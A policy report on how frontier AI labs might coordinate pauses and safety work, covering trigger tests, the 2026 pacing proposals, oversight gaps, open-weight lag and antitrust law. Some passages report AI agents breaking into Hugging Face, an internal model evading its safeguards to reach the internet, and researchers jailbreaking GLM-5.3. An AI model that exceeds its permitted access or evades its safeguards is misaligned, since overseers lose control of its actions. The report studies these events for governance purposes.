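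Lab B runs the test and reports that its model broke into four networks, one short of failing. Lab A suspects that Lab B gave its model poor tools or too little time. If each lab judges its own model, Lab B will be tempted to accept the result, but if Lab A is the judge, it will be tempted to find a fifth network. A neutral auditor would be more believable, but would need access to unreleased models, which OpenAI and Anthropic didn't give each other even in their 2025 joint exercise. The auditor would also need to know exactly which work has to stop. The pause will do little to slow Lab A if it can still use its half-trained model to write code, or start training a new one with a slightly different design.

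After six weeks Lab A changes its training data, and the model now breaks into only three networks. If Lab A can resume and keep its method secret, it gains time on Lab B because it failed first. If it has to share the method, Lab B gets six weeks of research without doing the work. The labs could all restart on the same day, but then the slowest would hold up the rest, and a lab with no model ready to train would have little reason to hurry. It seems fairest to let each lab resume when its own model passes, and to require Lab A to share only what the others need to remove this danger. Even then, Lab B might pass first because its model was easier to fix.

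In the worst case, nobody finds a fix. The agreement would then require an indefinite pause for these models, and the labs would face great pressure to decide that a limit of five networks had been too strict.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and to help it instead, according to the text in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. OpenAI would work out the details case by case. Euronews (2026) quotes the typical trigger as a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

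OpenAI's promise was simpler than a joint pause because it didn't need anyone else's agreement. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival cared enough about safety and had a better than even chance of success. Two well-informed people could estimate that chance at 30% and 70%, and neither could prove the other wrong. A rival that thought it had met the conditions couldn't have forced OpenAI to keep the promise.

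OpenAI's April 2026 principles omit the promise, and Euronews concluded that the company would no longer step aside. Earlier that month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. Helping a single project finish first would be nearly the opposite of sharing it broadly.

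### The proposals of 2026

In a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. According to Felstead, Anthropic also said that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The four imagined labs had agreed only on the trigger, and their agreement covered only the model that failed.

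The *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which lab employees published on 28 July, was more modest. It asked Washington to back work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The tools were for slowing down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), so the companies could endorse the letter without slowing down. A day later it had 1,224 signatures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

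On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, though without halting training or technical progress. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how AI goes wrong. He argued that now even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used that time to make models reliably do what people intend.

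Besides placing outside evaluators inside each lab, his plan called for two kinds of coordination:

- Among companies: frontier labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei accepted that parts of this would be legally difficult and need government support.
- Among governments: the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states, as far as that is possible and they can verify compliance.

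The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Amodei proposed four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. One level in between was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their missiles. The article objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

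Altman responded within hours. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also supported the general direction, Ya Libnan reported. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not, because he saw no need for labs to coordinate.

President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the commentator Alberto, also quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In China, the Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. So Amodei had persuaded most of his competitors but neither of the governments he needed most. The two governments did agree later that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't slow AI development.

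### What the labs did

OpenAI has paused training at least twice. Altman said in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the company had to pause model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model got past its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* that this second pause had a "real competitive cost", but they didn't give its length.

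Anthropic put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research continued, and he expected it to make up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the news site Freedom Bunker, reported that Anthropic also put new frontier releases on hold until it got better at spotting misuse.

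Anthropic also set a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable, though it can still use it for safety work. Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

None of these pauses appears to have been joint. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Anthropic's steps "voluntary and unilateral". OpenAI complains in its essay of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and cites its September pause as an example, so it probably did not coordinate that pause with its rivals.

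Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic hadn't announced its delay by then, so Google wasn't refusing to match it. But Hassabis had backed a slower pace only weeks earlier, and that doesn't seem to have slowed Google's releases.

OpenAI's September pause resembled the first half of the Alaga–Schuett scheme. After one of its models did something dangerous, OpenAI stopped work on its strongest models. No other lab has publicly said that it stopped similar work in response.

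At the end of November, both companies suggested rules that could trigger later pauses. Altman and Brockman wanted labs to share limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and to prove their safeguards before crossing each one. They suggested perplexity as one measure, which shows how poorly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. OpenAI decided to publish its progress on this measure, even though competitors could learn from it.

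A common score would help labs decide which models count as similar, but they would all have to use the same text and make sure that no model had seen it in training. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, also doesn't show directly whether the model can break into a network, and OpenAI would use it only alongside other tests. Amodei preferred to have a qualified agency set capability thresholds and block models that passed them without matching improvements in safety, but he didn't propose values for the thresholds.

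### Would outsiders catch up?

If only some labs pause, the others gain ground. Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown that lets "the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe. People who favour a pause often reply that the leading labs could pause briefly and still be ahead, but they disagree widely about how big the lead is.

Amodei considers a six-week pause "very substantial" because American frontier labs are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He also puts them rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, as Freedom Bunker reported. On these figures, six weeks is half of a three-month lead over another American lab, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. If all the American labs paused for the same six weeks, they would stay in the same order and still be well ahead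 of China, which is a strong reason to pause together rather than alone.

But Amodei wants an extra year or two. If Chinese labs kept up their present speed, American labs that reached a given level a year later would lose a year of their lead, whether they stopped for a year or spread one year's work over two. He assumes their lead is a year at most. So the reply works for a pause of weeks but not for the slowdown he hopes for, unless China slows down too or the lead grows. This is presumably why he also wants talks with China, tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on model copying.

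Other writers assume a larger lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, and that this advantage is growing. The advantage is hard to convert into months. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold each year, a tenfold advantage would equal a lead of about 17 months, but several labs share the American total.

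The newsletter mtslive, in *America First*, goes further and claims that only one country can produce a frontier model, so the United States might be able to slow down without waiting for China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if Chinese labs had to push the frontier forward themselves. If much of their progress comes from copying American models, they would soon have nothing new to copy during a pause, and might catch up without getting ahead. But nobody knows how much of their progress depends on copying, so it would be risky to plan a long pause around it.

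The value of a lead is also unclear. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. Manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. If a few months' lead doesn't decide much, giving it up for safety is a smaller sacrifice.

The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-player race, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting if it comes to expect greater harm to itself from a catastrophe, but cutting its supply of chips doesn't make it stop. If real governments behave like that, showing Beijing evidence of dangerous incidents might help more than chip controls. The article criticizes Amodei's September essay for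 having three paragraphs on chips and only one sentence on sharing such evidence.

Even in November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In reply, thezvi wanted him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who mattered. The question is fair because worries about China are a reason to include China in a pause, while Amodei's hopes for AI's benefits would count against even a worldwide pause.

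An American lab that refused to join would be a more immediate problem than China. It might be only three months behind, so a six-month pause by the others could put it three months ahead. Amodei favoured regulation over voluntary agreement because regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, The American Conservative). Zuckerberg's response in September suggests that Meta could well be unwilling to cooperate.

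## If every signatory complied, how much would still go untracked?

A lot would still go untracked, because labs can only report on their own chips, training runs and models. Even if every signatory tested its models as promised, reported its computing honestly and paused when it should, a company that never signed could still buy ten thousand chips, train a dangerous model and publish it. The signatories might not hear of the model until the day it came out.

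### What full oversight would involve

Under the full oversight that LawAI's memorandum describes, the government would track chips and training runs and could refuse to license them. A company that wanted ten thousand chips would need separate licenses to acquire them, train a model and publish it. LawAI proposes licensing the spread of finished models but not tracking it, presumably because nobody can keep track of copies of a file that anyone can download.

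LawAI asked whether the US government could do all this under the laws it had in 2024, and its short answer was no. Presidents don't normally create a licensing programme this significant without Congress, and LawAI thinks that in most cases they shouldn't. Each existing power also leaves a large gap:

- The Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from industry. President Biden used it to make developers of powerful models report on their training, security and safety tests, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Act might also let the government allocate chips only to companies that meet safety conditions, but no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War.
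- Export controls require a licence to send advanced chips to China, but not to sell them to a company at home. They also generally exempt software that its owner has made public.
- The government could attach safety conditions to federal grants and contracts. A lab could escape most of them by taking no federal money.

LawAI matches four kinds of voluntary agreement, but not joint research, to parts of the full regime. It calls compute accounting an imperfect substitute for tracking hardware, and other information sharing an imperfect substitute for tracking the creation of models. An agreement to pause when a lab discovers dangerous capabilities would be an imperfect substitute for licensing the spread of models. Shared safety standards would substitute for licensing the creation of models, though LawAI concedes that making a licence voluntary partly defeats its purpose. It prefers government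 regimes because they are easier to enforce and companies can't decline to take part.

LawAI's view of compute accounting seems too generous. If a lab reports that it used 10,000 chips for 24 days, the report shows that it had at least that many, but not how many more it has or who has the rest of the world's supply. Compute accounting is a better substitute for tracking creation.

### What each agreement would reveal or prevent

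| Agreement | Hardware tracking | Creation tracking | Control of spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | Nothing about who holds chips | Auditors learn which models signatories tested and whether they passed | Better security makes theft harder, but labs can still publish weights |
| Joint research and cross-testing | Nothing | Rivals learn what a tested model can do, usually after its release | A bad result may persuade a lab to delay or restrict a model |
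| Information sharing | Nothing, apart from occasional clues | Signatories learn of some dangerous capabilities and escapes | Signatories can warn each other of break-ins and block customers who copy models |
| Compute accounting | The minimum number of chips behind each reported run | The recipient learns which signatory is starting a large run, when, and how large | Nothing |
| Coordinated pause | Whether a signatory's known machines have stopped training, if someone checks | Signatories learn whose model failed a test | Signatories don't finish or release the dangerous model during the pause |

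Compute accounting's contribution to creation tracking is the strongest entry. If labs gave notice a few weeks ahead, the recipient would know about every large run by a signatory before it began. But LawAI wants the government to have this knowledge, and officials would learn nothing from notices that went only to an audit firm.

Whether a training run gets reported depends on where the labs set the compute threshold. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that the Chinese lab Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On Epoch's index of general capability, Kimi scored 148 and GPT-5 scored 150. Moonshot therefore nearly matched GPT-5 within six months, using about an eleventh of the compute. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have covered GPT-5 but missed Kimi, even if Moonshot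 had signed.

The hardware column is the weakest. Suppose chip makers sell a million advanced chips in a year, and the signatories' reports account for 600,000. The reports wouldn't show whether the other 400,000 were being used for weather forecasting or to train forty models at once, each on 10,000 chips.

Control of spread is weak in a different way, because the agreements cover theft but not publication. Amazon, a member of the Frontier Model Forum, published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The Forum's published conditions don't forbid this. OpenAI and Google, also members, have published weights.

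In principle, labs could restrict the publication of model weights further than the US government can. In the 1990s American courts struck down export rules that stopped people publishing encryption software, because the rules restricted free speech. LawAI thinks the government has a better case for restricting weights than it had for encryption software, since people can't read weights, but considers the law uncertain. A promise between companies not to publish weights above some level of capability wouldn't raise the same constitutional problem, but no announced agreement contains one.

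### Four models

Least goes untracked when a signatory trains on its own cluster. Whoever receives the compute reports knows when the run starts and how large it is, auditors know how the model performed in its tests, and the other signatories hear if it fails. None of them know what the rest of the cluster is doing or whether the signatory has done runs below the threshold.

If a signatory rents its chips rather than owning them, an auditor can compare the lab's report with the cloud provider's records. But the chips can go untracked once the lease ends. Suppose the lab rents 20,000 chips until March and reports everything it does with them. In April the provider rents the same chips to a company that hasn't signed. The chips haven't moved, but nobody has a duty to report how they are used.

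None of the entries in the table applies to a non-signatory, and the other labs may learn about its model only when it comes out. This happened with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. It gave access only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building such attacks, and that anyone could get it.

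Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so their comparison isn't neutral. Safeguards also matter less for an open-weight model like GLM-5.3, because users can remove them.

Anyone who gets a copy of a model's weights, whether published or stolen, has a finished model and no training run to report. Running the model also takes far fewer chips than training it. A lab that notices a theft can at least warn the other signatories, and everyone knows when weights are published, but nobody can take back the published copies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just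 four months ago*.

Publishing weights also has benefits that stealing them doesn't. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to get help from closed frontier models, but their guardrails blocked its requests. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on open-weight models, describes how Hugging Face defended itself with a GLM model instead. The benefits of a rule against publishing powerful weights would have to outweigh the loss of such uses.

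### Who is outside

The most important absentees are the Chinese labs. None belongs to the Forum, signed the White House Accord or is listed among the companies that signed the Paris Call. @IT cites the research firm RedMonk, which found in September that almost all of the largest and most capable open-weight models were Chinese, with a few American exceptions such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese models' share of business use rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. The 63% figure probably overstates their share of all business use, since many companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, a safety standard that only American labs follow would leave out many of the models companies use.

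Some open-weight developers elsewhere, such as Mistral, are partly covered by these agreements through the Paris Call. Meta is also partly covered, through the Forum and the Accord, though its chief executive opposes industry-wide coordination. Meta once released the weights of its best models, the Llama series, but it kept the weights of Muse Spark closed. If it keeps withholding the weights of its strongest models, its absence from other agreements will matter less for controlling the spread of models than for any agreement on the pace of development.

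### How long does an agreement among the leaders last?

An agreement among the leading labs covers a new capability until someone outside the agreement can offer it. The lag of open-weight models gives a rough estimate of how long that takes.

Raschka measured the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as an open-weight model to the day the developer published the open model's weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached its score. By 3 December, 93 days had passed since Claude Fable 5.1 reached that score, but the 64-day figure matters here because the agreement stopped covering that level of capability once people could download a model that had it.

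An agreement among the leading labs stops covering the whole frontier when the fastest outsider catches up. Slower outsiders don't change when that happens, including Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, which was 175 days behind the frontier when it came out.

Other measurements give longer lags:

- General capability: Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag since January at four months, in a finding from May 2026.
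- Cyberattacks: AISI found a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 separate tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network the gap was about seven months, though AISI considers that weaker evidence because it used fewer scenarios.
- Cyberattacks, with a newer model: GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later analysis for Epoch.

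Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. On that basis, Raschka's 64-day gap would be about four months. The private tests may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because outside companies sometimes run open models badly.

Labs also finish models before releasing them, so an agreement that applies during training starts earlier than the release dates used in these figures. Three to seven months after release is a reasonable estimate, with cyberattacks towards the longer end.

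The lag may be growing. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) suggested it could reach nine months, partly because American labs had made their models harder to copy. If so, labs can keep an agreement effective for longer by helping each other detect copying, as three already do.

A delay of a few months can be useful. Through Project Glasswing, defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable open-weight model. The flaws still have to be fixed, but software companies can often issue a fix within weeks. The same delay would probably help less against a biological weapon, since vaccines and stockpiles take longer to prepare.

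### If chip makers and cloud providers signed too

Nvidia has signed the White House Accord, but the Accord's announced terms cover internal controls on models, not chip sales. If chip makers agreed to report every large sale, the reports would begin to account for hardware by identifying the first buyer of each batch. Chips would go untracked again if that buyer resold them without reporting the sale.

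Cloud providers could follow a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. As LawAI describes it, the rule would make American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any deal that could let a foreign customer train an advanced model useful for cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of their services would have to make similar checks. The emergency law behind the rule applies only to dealings with foreign countries and nationals, but a voluntary version could also cover American customers.

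Three of the four cases would become easier to track. Sales records would show how large a signatory's whole cluster was, so an auditor could ask about chips missing from its reports. The tenant that took over the 20,000 rented chips in April would have to identify itself. A non-signatory would become visible if it bought or rented from a company that had signed. Published and stolen weights would remain hard to track, because a cloud provider can see that a customer is using its chips without knowing which model the customer is running.

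But some of the most important outsiders may stop buying from these companies. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips and rewriting its software to run on them. If Huawei doesn't sign, American suppliers will know less about DeepSeek as it switches.

### What governments already know and control

Unlike agreements among labs, export controls can affect labs that haven't signed one. The Commerce Department recently tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Zhipu then reportedly delayed some releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and data centres in Asia were left with spare capacity.

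Export controls are a patchy way to track hardware, though. Officials learn from licence applications who wants chips in a restricted country, but not who holds them in the United States. The rentals also show that officials can know where a chip is without knowing who is using it. Companies adapt to the controls, too. After Washington restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips in October 2022, Nvidia sold modified versions to China, and it took a year for a new rule to cover them.

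Reporting laws give governments more information about models. The European notification requirement at 10²⁵ FLOP applies to any lab that puts its model on the European market, including a Chinese lab that would never join an American standards body. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance*. In November Australia announced that it would require every frontier AI company operating there to allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government hasn't yet published a draft law or said which models the law would cover.

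The US government has also started to control releases without a licensing law. In June 2026 it effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls this a de facto licensing scheme. In August the government reportedly finished a framework for such models but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

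Even an American licensing law would close only part of the gap. If the courts allowed it, the law might make Amazon ask permission before publishing a model like Ergo, but it couldn't make Z.ai ask before publishing the next GLM. The US government could only make it harder for Z.ai to get chips.

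## Does competition law allow labs to cooperate on safety?

US competition law probably allows most safety cooperation between labs, but it could well prohibit an agreement to slow down together. Good motives don't exempt competitors from the law. Both the government and customers can sue, so a lab could still be sued even if officials approve of what it is doing.

### What the Sherman Act prohibits

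Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans any agreement between companies that is "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover almost any business deal, so courts usually apply one of two tests, as Felstead explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025):

- Illegal in itself, or per se: courts condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output without hearing any justification, because such agreements are so likely to do harm.
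- Rule of reason: courts weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. They judge most agreements this way.

If the two scaffolding firms agree that an engineer will check every scaffold, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, and might find that customers gain more from better scaffolds than they lose from the delay. If the firms also agree that neither will put up more than ten scaffolds a month, so that their engineers have time for the checks, they are limiting output. A court could rule against that limit without considering whether the checks save lives.

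A joint pause looks much more like the limit of ten scaffolds, because the labs would promise each other to develop or release less for a time. A lab that pauses alone doesn't break section 1, which applies only to agreements. Labs that pause because a law requires them to don't break it either.

Even under the rule of reason, labs might struggle to defend a pause on safety grounds. An association of engineers once banned its members from competing on price and told the Supreme Court that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", as Felstead notes. Labs would therefore do better to show that an agreement improves competition, for instance by letting customers compare the safety of models, than to argue that competition is dangerous.

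The most helpful precedent for labs probably comes from college football. The Supreme Court declined to automatically condemn limits on televised games, because teams can't play each other without agreeing on some rules, but it still ruled against the league. Labs could argue that AI also needs common limits, but they already sell models without such limits. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with pauses triggered by a failed test, since an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who weren't party to any deal.

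A lab may avoid an agreement even if it would probably win in court. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue. A case can take years, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

### From published methods to a joint pause

| Agreement | Legal exposure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety methods | Very low | Each lab could publish alone, and every competitor can use the result |
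| Sharing vulnerabilities | Low | Technical warnings reveal little about prices or plans |
| Common tests | Low to moderate | Customers can compare models, but a standard may shut out smaller rivals |
| Exchanging plans for training runs | High | Labs that know each other's plans can hold back together without saying so |
| Joint pause | Very high | Labs limit output by agreement |

Legal writers disagree most about the middle of this ranking. Felstead thinks testing each other's models and sharing incident reports are unlikely to raise serious concerns. Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket that even Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave more than 40 companies early access to Mythos, might break section 1. Google could use Mythos to fix its browser, for example, while smaller competitors had to wait.

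Singh's objection is strongest when companies share something valuable and exclude others, and weaker when a warning reaches every developer who needs it. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange is an intermediate case because it shares warnings, but only among its six members. Opening it to other labs, as the Forum has planned to do, would probably reduce its legal risk and make it more useful.

Some agreements would be legally risky even if they were meant to improve safety. Felstead gives the example of two labs that agree on a minimum price for their safest models to fund safety research, which would be price fixing. If one lab agreed to serve businesses and the other consumers, to avoid duplicating work, they would be dividing up the market.

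Sharing plans for training runs is a less clear-cut case, but a lab that knows when a rival's next model will be ready can decide how hard it needs to compete. Reporting the plans only to a neutral body would reduce this risk.

The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Separate contracts with a common auditor are easier to defend than a direct promise between labs, according to Felstead, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. The duties to notify, verify and penalise that would make a pause effective would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement.

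Much shorter delays raise the same problem. Under a recent executive order, labs can voluntarily give the government 30 days to review a new model before release. Three labs might each like to give it 90 days, but not if that means releasing two months after the others. Each could lawfully wait alone, but if they agreed to wait together, a court might treat the agreement as a limit on output, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The same could happen if labs agreed to release new models only to trusted customers at first, to give Chinese competitors less chance to copy them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have cautiously discussed how to detect copying, but because of antitrust concerns they haven't discussed how to counter it.

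### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for a waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

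Both companies may be right, because they seem to have had different agreements in mind. Lehane was describing the work behind the planned standards body, which mostly involves tests and audits. Amodei also wanted labs to agree on limits to the rate of progress, which is much closer to limiting output. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

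The Justice Department says existing law already allows some cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, agreed that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argued that labs can cooperate more than the debate over a waiver suggests.

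Others doubt the labs' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Lawmakers and smaller technology companies have asked whether an exemption would mainly strengthen the largest labs. They have the same worry about shared standards.

Private plaintiffs can sue even if the Justice Department tolerates cooperation between labs. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' public statements rather than leaked emails or secret witnesses, and they don't claim that the executives' safety concerns are fake. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal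 risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent.

The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Praising a competitor's essay isn't a promise to slow down, and Google released four Gemini models that autumn. But the lawsuit gives every lab's lawyers a reason to discourage executives from discussing the pace of development with rivals, or even from openly asking whether they're allowed to.

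### The protections available now

Until December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies presumed a collaboration lawful if its members had no more than 20% of the market or, for research, if at least three independent projects could substitute for theirs. The leading labs would probably have been too big to benefit, but the guidelines also explained how officials would judge larger collaborations.

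The agencies withdrew the guidelines and, in February 2026, asked the public what a replacement should include. Comments closed in May, and the agencies had issued no replacement by the summer, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. In September the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included debate in mid-November over whether labs needed clearer guidance, which suggests that none had appeared. New guidelines would reassure labs about enforcement by the two agencies, and courts might find them persuasive, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

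Labs can also ask the Justice Department for a business review of a specific plan. The department can answer that it doesn't currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. It answered quickly when medical suppliers wanted to work together during the Covid-19 pandemic, as Singh points out, but reviews often take months. Even a favourable answer only describes the department's present intentions. Felstead suggests that labs may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them more worried.

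The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives firmer protection for joint research. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to research that companies carry out under a contract. If the companies notify the government, they are liable only for actual damages instead of three times that amount. The Act also covers organisations that develop standards, which might help the planned standards body. However, it excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products, so it wouldn't protect a joint pause.

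Felstead thinks this law would cover a good deal of joint testing. Just Security calls it mostly unhelpful, because researchers who discover an urgent problem can't wait for lawyers to draft a contract. The law is better suited to planned exercises, like the one OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2025, than to urgent calls between labs, such as one about a model that has just escaped.

A phone call might instead come under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats, or help each other deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. The act would cover a lab that told its rivals which internet addresses an attacker was using, but it would be harder to apply to a warning that a new model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act already covers relevant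 AI research, while Just Security says it doesn't cover the new risks.

The law may also lapse. A stopgap measure keeps it in force only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035.

### The attempt to extend the cybersecurity exemption

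On 23 July 2026, two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would give AI labs a similar exemption. Just Security published a detailed description of the bill by people who had worked on an earlier version and advised the sponsors, so they aren't neutral.

The bill covers six risks:

- theft or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, including by copying models
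- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious harm to critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or switch it off
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
- weak security that could lead to one of these dangers or benefit one of the four countries

Labs could share information about these risks and help each other reduce them. They could also coordinate delays in developing or releasing a model if they notified the Justice Department first. No other protection discussed so far clearly covers a joint pause.

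Labs would have to prove they acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce one of the six risks. An earlier version from June, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), allowed no more than an "insubstantial part" of the cooperation to serve any other purpose.

That test could be difficult for a pause to meet. Suppose Lab B's new model fails a cyberattack test, and Labs A and B agree to delay their next releases by two months. The delay reduces a real danger, but it also stops B from getting ahead, because A's model was already running late. A would have to convince a court that it had agreed because of the danger and not because of its schedule.

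Latta's amendment would also have kept the labs' notices to the government secret. Secrecy would protect details an attacker could use, but customers might never learn that their suppliers had agreed to delay a product. They would then have little chance of challenging a delay motivated more by profit than safety.

### How section 708 works

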